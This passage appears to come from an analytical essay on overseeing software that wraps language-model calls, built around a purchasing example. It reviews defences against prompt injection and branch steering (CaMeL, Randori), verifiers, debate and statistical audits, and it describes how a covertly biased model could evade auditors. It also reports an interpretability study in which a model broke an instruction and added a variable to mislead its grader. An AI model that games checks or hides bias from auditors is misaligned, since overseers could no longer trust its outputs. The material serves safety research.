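This kind of steering works best when the suppliers' scores are close. The call can reverse any gap under 10 points by shifting each score less than one standard deviation. To reverse a gap of 30 points, it would have to shift the scores by more than 15 points on average, or three standard deviations. The firm therefore loses little on each purchase, but A could win most of the close contests for years.

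A coarser scale would help in this example. With five levels, each 20 points wide, A and B would both be in the top level, and the program could break the tie by price. To rank B below A, the call would have to treat a score of 90 as less than 80, an error of more than two standard deviations. But suppliers on either side of a boundary, such as 79 and 81, would be easier to reorder.

### What a search algorithm guarantees

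Some search algorithms come with a proof that they find the best plan, which might seem to protect a wrapper from bad estimates. The best-known is A\*, which builds plans step by step. For each point $n$ that it could continue from, it calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting there and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. It always continues from the point with the lowest total, and it stops when that point is the goal.

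A\* guarantees the lowest-cost plan if $h(n)$ never exceeds the true remaining cost. To see why, suppose it is about to return a plan that costs $C$, although the best plan costs $C^*$, which is less. Some point on the best plan has yet to be explored, and A\* has found the lowest-cost way to reach it. Since the estimate at that point is not too high, the cost of reaching it plus the estimate is at most $C^*$. A\* would therefore have explored that point before returning the plan that costs $C$.

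The proof fails if an estimate is too high. Suppose a delivery can go through a northern depot, which costs €200 to reach and €500 from there, or a southern depot, which costs €300 to reach and €600 from there. The northern route is cheaper, at €700 against €900. But if a model call estimates the remaining cost from the northern depot at €800, that route's estimated total becomes €1,000. A\* then follows its rule correctly but takes the southern route, reaches the goal for €900 and stops without finding the cheaper plan.

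By the same reasoning, if no estimate is too high by more than $\epsilon$, the plan costs at most $C^* + \epsilon$. In the example, an error of €300 raised the cost by €200. Estimates that are too low can't make the search miss the best plan, but they can slow it down, which matters if the program has a time limit.

Whether a system keeps the guarantee depends on how it uses the model. *LLM-A\** (2024) adds a model's estimate of difficulty to the usual value of $h(n)$. This can speed up the search, but the total may overestimate the remaining cost, so the guarantee no longer holds. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a model writes the estimating function for a whole class of tasks and a proof that the function never overestimates. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof, and A\* then uses the function on new tasks without calling the model again. A poor function could still slow the search but could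 not make A\* return a worse plan.

That works when a formal description of the task determines the true remaining cost. The purchasing program has no such description, and no condition on its scores guarantees that the best supplier is among the three it keeps.

### How CaMeL separates the program from outside text

Security researchers have developed several designs that protect a program from prompt injection. The most influential is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Applied to the purchase, it would work like this:

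1. A *privileged* model reads the firm's request, but not the directory, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and carries out all its actions.
3. When the program needs information from a directory entry, it calls a *quarantined* model. This model can't use any tools and only returns a value, such as a score.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before an important action, such as placing an order, a piece of code called a *policy* checks the labels and allows or blocks the action.

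Text in a directory entry can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before anything reads the directory. But the text can still change a score. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish *control-flow integrity* (outside text can't change the program's structure) from *data-flow security* (outside text can't manipulate the values the program uses). Separating the two models provides only control-flow integrity, and CaMeL relies on its policies for data-flow security. Foerster and colleagues call an attack *branch steering* when it uses false values to send a program down an existing branch. Model calls can steer the purchasing program in the same way, except that the false values would come from the model.

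Returned values have more influence on what a program does when it has more branches. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, CaMeL's programs averaged 3.7 branches. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to operate a computer through its screen, the average rose to 39.7, because each program needed branches for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events that couldn't be predicted when it was written. On a benchmark of computer-use tasks, the best version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models without this protection.

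In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how much separating the planning model from the reading model helps against false values. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a separated one. The researchers then had the planner set limits on each branch in advance, such as which sites it could contact and what values it could send. With these limits, no attack succeeded, and the system kept 97% of the separated agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

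The result is less reassuring for the purchasing program. An attack counted as successful only if it led to a harmful action that broke the limits, so the test did not measure whether attacks could steer a program's actions within those limits. An order to B would satisfy any limits the firm was likely to set, because B is in the firm's own directory and the order is within its budget.

### What the protection costs

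According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. More recent tests suggest that its performance depends heavily on whether the policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table gives the share of runs without attacks in which each agent completed the task:

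| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, protection always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are 19 to 27 percentage points, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies are not meaningful. But CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with its policies on, because some tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on its contents. A strict policy forbids untrusted text from determining a payment, which makes those tasks impossible.

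The firm would face the same conflict, because its order has to depend on the directory's information about the suppliers. If a policy kept that information from influencing the order, the program couldn't choose a supplier, and if the policy allowed it, false information could affect the choice. Randori handles this with explicit exceptions, which the planner writes into its program before anything reads outside text. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks against it succeeded. Both involved a task that required the agent to follow payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

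CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Without the policies, a few attacks succeeded, including two in which text from outside controlled the whole task even though the program was fixed. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop with an option for every available tool, so the file's text could trigger any of them.

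Outside text can also gain control when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent delegate work to others, each with its own CaMeL protection. When the coordinator put retrieved text into a request, the next agent treated the whole request as trusted and could add a step to its program. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. When the researchers required agents to pass instructions and retrieved data separately, no attacks succeeded.

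All these tests ran with the policies off, but CaMeL still reduced performance. On a set of tasks about industrial equipment, protecting each agent separately lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data and couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

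### What these designs assume about the model

CaMeL is mainly meant to protect a cooperative model from outsiders. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions and the results of some tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps: trust in the initial request, manipulated outputs and *side channels* (indirect ways for information to leak).

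CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to write a program that serves the request. If that model leaned towards B, it could write a program that favoured B, for example through a tie-break rule. People could find such a rule by reading the program, but CaMeL writes a new program for every request, and each one needs a review before it runs, by a person or an automatic plan checker. The purchasing program was written once, so programmers can take their time reviewing it. CaMeL's programs averaged about 52 lines in AgentDojo and 213 in Foerster and colleagues' version for computer use.

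The policies provide some protection against a bad planner. Garby and colleagues proved a strong version of this for LLMbda, the language in which they built Randori. Even if an attacker fully controls the planner, its program can't get past the label checks on sensitive tools, provided the program contains no exceptions and the developers have set up the labels and checks correctly. But the language lets a planner write exceptions freely. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found cases where its interpreter treats a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it. Labels also record where a value came from and who may read it, which doesn't establish that B was the right supplier.

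The quarantined model can't use tools, but the program still acts on the values it returns. If that model favours B on its own, the program will use B's inflated score just as it would use one inflated by misleading text.

Another pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe offers some protection against both. A separate call scores each item, and ordinary code combines the results. In their résumé example, a dishonest applicant can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's. If the purchasing program scored suppliers this way, the call that scored A wouldn't be given B's entry or score, so it couldn't calculate how many points A needed to win. A fixed bias towards A would still work, because a call can give A 4 extra points, or B 4 fewer, without any information about the other supplier. The firm could remove the suppliers' names before scoring, but the model might still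 recognise A from its prices or product range.

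## What a wrapper can check without seeing inside the call

If ordinary code can verify the answer from a model call, a firm may not need to rule out a bias inside the call. A verified answer is right even if the call was planning ahead, hiding a message or favouring a supplier. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run was easy to audit because code could check its answers. How much this helps with other tasks depends on which answers code can test.

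### Why checking a plan is easier than finding one

Automated planning is the clearest example. A classical planning task has a list of facts that are each true or false, a set of actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which change some of the facts. With $n$ facts there are up to $2^n$ possible situations, so a task with 100 facts can have about $10^{30}$.

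In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether such a task has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, with no limit on time. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Checking a plan that somebody else has found is much easier:

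1. Start from the facts that hold at the beginning.
2. For each action in turn, confirm that its preconditions hold, and then update the facts. Reject the plan if a precondition fails.
3. After the last action, confirm that the goal holds.

For a given task, the time needed to check a plan grows in proportion to the plan's length. The code that does the checking needs no information about GPT-5. GPT-5's longest plan in the planning tests had 1,729 steps, so the code repeats its middle step 1,729 times.

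But the plan can be very long. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi has $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks and more than $10^{18}$ for 60. Checking takes little compute only if the plan is short enough to write down, as most business plans are.

### Letting the model propose and code decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher in automated planning, has built a general design on this difference. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a model generates a candidate plan and external critics, which may be programs or people, check it. If a critic finds a fault, the wrapper can send the criticism back to the model and prompt it again. A critic is *sound* if it passes only plans that meet its requirement. If all the critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs meets their requirements, but the loop may never output one.

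The first half of that title looks outdated, since the newest models solve about as many competition tasks as classical planners. But the design doesn't depend on that claim, because a sound critic gives the same guarantee whether the planner is poor and guesses or is good and has a preference of its own.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) builds the check into the planning. Its system, LMPLAN, asks a model for a Python program that can handle a whole class of tasks, such as delivering packages by truck. When a task arrives, ordinary code works out which actions are possible, the program chooses one, and the code applies it. If the program chooses an impossible action, the code picks a possible one at random. The code returns a plan only when the goal has been reached, so every plan it returns is valid.

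DeepSeek-R1 and two of Google's Gemini Flash models each wrote ten programs per class of tasks, and code selected the one that did best on ten small problems. The selected programs then had 30 minutes for each of 900 larger problems in ten classes. They solved 563, compared with 557 for the classical planner LAMA. They solved every problem in six classes and none in two others. With a systematic search guided by model-written code as a fallback, LMPLAN solved 630.

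This arrangement suits oversight because the model finishes its work before the first real task arrives, and people can read the programs it wrote. But valid plans can still be bad, and on some delivery problems LMPLAN's plan costs were up to 100 times LAMA's. Chen and colleagues found that the programs sometimes randomly chose unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones. The plans still delivered every package, so they passed the validity check. A program that made the same detours because it favoured a particular depot would also pass.

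### What the purchasing program's checker misses

The purchasing program's checker would stop an order for €41,000 or one that would take 25 days to arrive. But it reads the price and the delivery time from the purchase plan, where the third model call entered them. To avoid relying on the model, the code has to look up both figures in the supplier directory. It could also confirm that the supplier exists and that the order is for 200 chairs.

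None of these rules would reveal that the first call left supplier H off its list, because an order to B breaks none of them. Code can confirm that B's offer is acceptable by examining that offer alone, but checking whether B is the best choice requires comparing it with every other supplier.

The firm could have code search the directory for every supplier of office chairs that meets the price and delivery limits, and require the first call to list each one or give a reason for leaving it out. That would work for details that the directory records in a standard form. The search would miss H if its entry said "workspace seating". Code also could not judge whether a stated reason was good.

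Each rule of this kind takes a decision away from the model. If code could compare suppliers on everything the firm cared about, the firm wouldn't need the scoring call. It uses a model because buyers rely partly on *tacit knowledge*, which they can't fully write down. Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that it isn't feasible to write sound verifiers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for as good a critic as any. If the firm had a second model call review the scores, that call's judgement would be just as hard to check.

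### An exact solver for a problem that a model wrote

The firm could instead have a model translate its request into a formal problem and let a solver find the best supplier, much as LLM+P does with planning tasks. Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Qing Lyu and colleagues, 2023) was another early version of this approach. Because a deterministic solver computes the answer from the model's translation, the recorded steps are the ones that produce the answer, which ordinary written reasoning can't guarantee.

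The guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. Suppose the firm's limit of €40,000 includes tax, but the translation applies it to prices before tax. An offer of €37,000 then passes without any mistake by the solver, and the firm pays €44,400 once 20% tax is added.

A model can also steer the result through its translation. If it added the condition that a supplier must have previously delivered at least 200 chairs in a single order, and only B had done so, the solver would choose B and could prove that no other supplier qualified. But a buyer could see that condition and object to it, which is harder to do with a score of 88.

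The same gap exists in other designs. LMPLAN's plans are valid relative to a formal description of the task. Chen and colleagues assume somebody has supplied this description, and they note that other researchers generate such descriptions from ordinary text. In Kambhampati's framework, models may help users complete a vague request and help experts build the description that the critics rely on, so a model can help write the standard that its own plans must meet.

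A wrapper can check a translation by turning it back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original request. It can also collect several translations and have a theorem prover test whether they are logically equivalent. If three of five translations include tax in the limit and two don't, a person knows to check how the request treats tax. If all five leave it out, the prover confirms only that they agree, and copies of the same model may well share a misreading.

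### Looking for a bias across many purchases

When no rule can settle a single case, an auditor can look for a pattern across many. Consider again the call that shifts the difference between two suppliers' scores by 8 points. Suppose the auditor later learns the true scores. Honest errors in the difference have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so the average error over $n$ purchases has a standard error of

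$$\frac{7.1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error is about 3.5 points after 4 purchases, so a constant shift of 8 points is a little over two standard errors. Auditors might reasonably use two standard errors as their threshold, since honest errors exceed it in a given direction only about 2% of the time. They would then detect the shift about 60% of the time after 4 purchases and 98% after 13.

If the call shifts the scores in only one purchase out of 100, the average shift is 0.08 points. The standard error must then fall to 0.04 points before the shift reaches the threshold, which requires

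$$n = \left(\frac{7.1}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 31{,}000$$

purchases. A firm that bought something every working day would need about 125 years.

An auditor who suspected the right orders would do much better, but it is hard to know which orders to suspect. Suppose the call shifts scores only for orders above €1 million, and one order in 100 is that large. About four of 400 purchases would be above that threshold, and the auditor could examine them separately.

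The firm may also never learn the true scores, because it finds out how B performed but not how D would have. The firm could ask experienced buyers to score some of the suppliers without seeing the model's scores. If the buyers' errors were independent of the model's and just as large, the auditor would need twice as many purchases. If the buyers shared the model's bias, the comparison would not reveal it.

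People could also examine a random sample of calls closely. If they audit a share $a$ of all calls and $k$ calls are faulty, the chance that the audit includes at least one faulty call is about $1 - (1-a)^k$:

| Share of calls audited | 1 faulty call | 5 faulty calls | 20 faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These are also the chances of detecting a fault if auditors recognise every faulty call they check. If they recognise only half, a 5% audit would detect at least one of 20 faulty calls about 40% of the time.

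Random audits therefore work fairly well against a call that often does a little harm, but poorly against one that goes wrong only once, on the most important purchase. The firm would do better to review every large order before the code places it. The reviewers would still need some way to judge whether the scores were right.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One option is to ask for an argument, as in *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In one version, the system defending the answer divides its case into smaller claims, and its opponent challenges one that it considers false. The systems repeat this process on the challenged claim until they reach one the person can judge. The person therefore needs to follow only a small part of an argument that may be far too long to read in full.

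In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Their team had tested debate on physics questions with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, and neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

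*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest system claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. It and its opponent in the debate can both run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both can tell that one of the claims about the ranges is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

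Spot checks are likely to miss a single error in a long argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking 50 steps at random finds it 5% of the time. Auditing 5% of model calls gives the same chance of finding a single faulty call. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could support an argument only if the argument was small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

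Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for the debate. One system, the *prover*, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely the possible combinations of answers are, without having to find the false subclaim. The prover then selects a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person can judge the last claim. The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and more points when the error is larger.

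Suppose an argument needs ten subclaims to be true and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole argument a 0% chance, because every combination to which it assigns any probability contains one false subclaim. The prover can't find a subclaim for which 90% is a bad estimate, so it gains almost nothing and the false argument fails.

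The drawback is that an estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument by doubting each part a little. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that is *stable*. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

$$\rho\,\epsilon,$$

where $\rho$ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs 100 subclaims to be true has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion false every time.

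The method also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument and that human judgement is reliable on the final, smallest claims. The estimator may need a lot of computation, since the amount includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof that false arguments fail applies on average over many questions, so a false argument could still, in rare cases, succeed on an important one. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The work is theoretical and leaves open how often real decisions have stable arguments that a model can find.

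The choice of a supplier may have no such argument behind it. A model might score B highly because B's entry resembles those of thousands of good firms in its training data. Barnes and Christiano thought debate suited knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and probably would not work well for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Much of what the scoring call contributes is knowledge from patterns.

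### Reading the model's internal state

When checking the output and an argument for it is not enough, researchers can examine the network's internal state. Many firms lack the access this requires. A company that buys answers from a provider usually receives only text, so it would have to run an open model or ask the provider to examine the model.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe internal states in ordinary language. One copy of a model receives the internal state at a single token and writes a short description. Another copy tries to reconstruct that state from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal states, where 0% means always guessing the average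 and 100% means perfect reconstruction.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the Anthropic researchers compared them with other evidence. In one case, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model was instructed not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. Its output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions of its internal state mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. A checker could have rejected the script by searching the code for macros, but would have accepted it if it relied on the variable.

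The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any token mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten sets, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both about designing tests.

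Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly by rewriting the prompts for 11 sets of tests to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although some differences were small enough to be noise. They regard the measure as useful for comparing situations but not as an estimate of how strongly the model suspects a test.

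In another experiment, an AI agent audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the scoring of its answers and to hide that it was doing so. With access to the descriptions, the agent could identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data. The result depended on where in the network the descriptions came from. Those from just before the middle mentioned the biased scoring, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

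The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at several nearby tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. If one description of the scoring call's internal state mentioned a preference for B, the firm would have reason to investigate, but not enough evidence to conclude that the call preferred B.

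Compute is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in 2,000 tokens of reasoning would produce a million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the 50 sampled tokens indicated less awareness of being tested than the model's written output did. A call that returns only seven scores would take relatively little compute to examine in full.

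*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces another tool, the *Jacobian lens*. The researchers calculated how small changes in a model's internal state affect the probability of each possible token, at that point or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. For a new internal state, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output.

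For example, the researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such replacements produced the intended answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the model used the patterns, which could not be established just by reading them.

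But the patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states, and the model can do some tasks without them. In one experiment, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, and it broke the lines in about the right place although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had information about the length in both cases, but it was readable through the lens only when the task required the model to state the length or reason with it.

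The purchasing program would be a difficult case for the lens. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many company names take several. Replacements also worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in a form the lens doesn't capture.

The lens would be more likely to detect a plan to exclude H because it might beat B than a habit of scoring B too high. The plan would require the model to reason about later steps, and the lens often reveals such reasoning. A habit from training could work more like the line breaks and not show up in the lens. The firm would still have to compare scores across many purchases to find it.

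## How the risk changes as single calls become more capable

The firm could replace the model behind its purchasing program without changing a line of code. The new record would look much like the old one, but an auditor might learn less from it, because four things can change with the model:

- *Work per call*: how much of the job the model can do before the program gets an answer back.
- *Unwritten reasoning*: how much of that work the model can do without producing text.
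- *Prediction of the wrapper*: how well the model can work out what the code will do with its answer.
- *Inclination*: how readily the model uses these abilities against its stated task.

A model's work per call, unwritten reasoning, ability to predict the wrapper and inclination to do harm don't have to grow together. A model might do a week's work in one run and write down every step. Another might reason silently for a long time but do no harm, because all of that reasoning goes into choosing good chairs. Researchers have measured work per call fairly well and unwritten reasoning roughly, but they have hardly any evidence on how well models predict what the wrapper will do. Results from tests of inclination are hard to interpret because models often recognise them as tests.

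### Larger pieces and fewer places to look

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, put rough numbers on work per call. Suppose a job would take a skilled person 8 hours. A wrapper divides it into pieces as long as the model's horizon, gives each piece to an agent, and treats the agent's whole run as one call. With METR's 2026 figures, the job divides like this:

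| Model | Time horizon | Pieces in an 8-hour job | Hand-overs before the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 138 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 1 | 0 |

At each hand-over, the wrapper stores an output that a person or a checker can examine before the work continues. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the number of chances to stop the job midway in this wrapper would have fallen from 137 to zero.

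The purchasing program could shrink in the same way. A stronger model could read the request and the directory and return a finished purchase plan. One line would then replace lines 2 to 5 of the record, and the record would no longer contain a list showing that H was missing.

These numbers are rough. At a 50% horizon, half the pieces fail, so a chain of eight pieces would succeed at the first attempt about once in 256 runs. The wrapper needs a checker that can recognise failed pieces and rerun them. If it has one, and if attempts are independent, each piece takes two attempts on average. METR also changed its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Of the four figures, only the one for Opus 4.6 comes from after that change. But even if GPT-5's horizon were 20% shorter, the job would still take three pieces.

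The agents that METR tests also make many model calls during a run, so a 12-hour piece counts as one call only if the firm ignores everything in between. Someone could store the large amount of intermediate text, but it would be harder to check than the hand-overs. Programmers choose the form of a hand-over in advance and can write a checker for it, while an agent decides during the run what its intermediate results are and whether to write them down.

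### How deep models are and could become

A model's architecture limits how long it can reason between one readable token and the next. This limit, called opaque serial depth, has risen slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues calculated it for many of them and found that none of those that reason in text exceeded about 17,000 operations. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Their method gives lower counts than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method (1,954 versus 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B), so the 17,000 isn't comparable with the latter's 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

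For a standard Transformer with $L$ layers, an internal width of $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives a depth of $100 \times (52 + 20 + 17) = 8{,}900$ operations. Doubling the width adds only 400 operations, and doubling the length of the text adds 100. To double the depth, a developer has to double the number of layers.

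Developers have not been doing that quickly. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use during a forward pass. If that number grows with the square root of training compute, as a well-known scaling rule recommends, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so the yearly growth in depth would be

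$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22,$$

or a doubling every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues allow that developers may find it worthwhile to add depth somewhat faster.

Two recent open models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 operations come from repeatedly adjusting sets of 16 numbers. This adjustment uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't hold a plan, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the high figure as a flaw in their measure. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which gets its extra depth from a different attention mechanism that could carry real reasoning.

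Other architectures could increase depth much faster. A *looped Transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 60 layers twice gives about the depth of an ordinary 120-layer model, but a developer could run them twenty times. In a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of tokens, 1,000 steps would increase the depth from 8,900 to 8.9 million. Ordinary growth of 1.22 times a year would take about 34 years to reach that depth.

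Such a change could also affect what calls pass to one another. Sheffield and colleagues expect that once developers have models that reason in internal numbers, it may be easy to let the models send those numbers to each other. If the scoring call passed the third call its internal state instead of a list of scores, an auditor would have nothing to read between the two calls.

Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a looped Transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor, because the models just before it may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even shallower. Such an increase would equal several years of ordinary growth in depth.

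The experts whom Fortune interviewed for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

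### Questions answered without written reasoning

Researchers test what a model has learned to do with its depth by telling it to answer immediately and comparing its success with the time people need for the same questions. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 3.5 minutes. He found that this time horizon had been doubling every nine months.

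Astra is far above that trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At one doubling every nine months, an increase of that size would take more than two years, but Astra came out within months of Sol. AISI warns that its estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

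*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used a broader set of 37 tests and had trouble getting a number at all. The usual method fits a curve for the success rate $p$ on questions that take people a time $t$,

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $a$ describes how steeply success falls as questions get longer. On the 31 tests with very short answers, the best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. But $a$ was only 0.28, so the curve was nearly flat: success was already down to 80% on questions that take people one minute.

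Part of the problem was that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and the set had too few long questions to show where it would fail. The researchers added ten imaginary tests with questions of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, and their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that the upper end of the range comes from the assumption, since the data don't rule out Astra solving half of a new set of 2-to-4-hour questions. This reader would say only that the horizon, if Astra has a meaningful one, is probably above 8 minutes.

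That seems the safer conclusion, and the differences between tests matter more than the average. Astra's horizon was about 15 minutes on competition mathematics and around half a minute on KenKen, a number puzzle.

Rohan Subramani avoided the problem of leaked questions by writing 24 new prompts for *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). Most of them require a chain of facts. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Longer versions describe the city indirectly. Subramani ran each version 20 or 50 times, and neither model used any reasoning tokens:

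| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and used few prompts, but it makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation for the whole jump. It also shows that a 30-minute horizon in mathematics is a poor guide to other tasks, because people who know the facts could answer even the longest of these questions in under two minutes.

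Even meaningless extra text can help a model. In the LessWrong tests, adding a list of counting numbers to the question raised Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics by up to 12 percentage points. The numbers give the network more positions to compute on in parallel but hardly change the length of the longest chain of sequential steps, so depth alone doesn't determine how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning.

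For the purchasing program, these results make it harder to rely on the model's inability to plan without notes, since leaving out supplier H so that B wins involves only about four events. But nobody has tested Astra on anything like this, and looking up facts is a different task from predicting what a program will do.

### What Astra's reasoning leaves out

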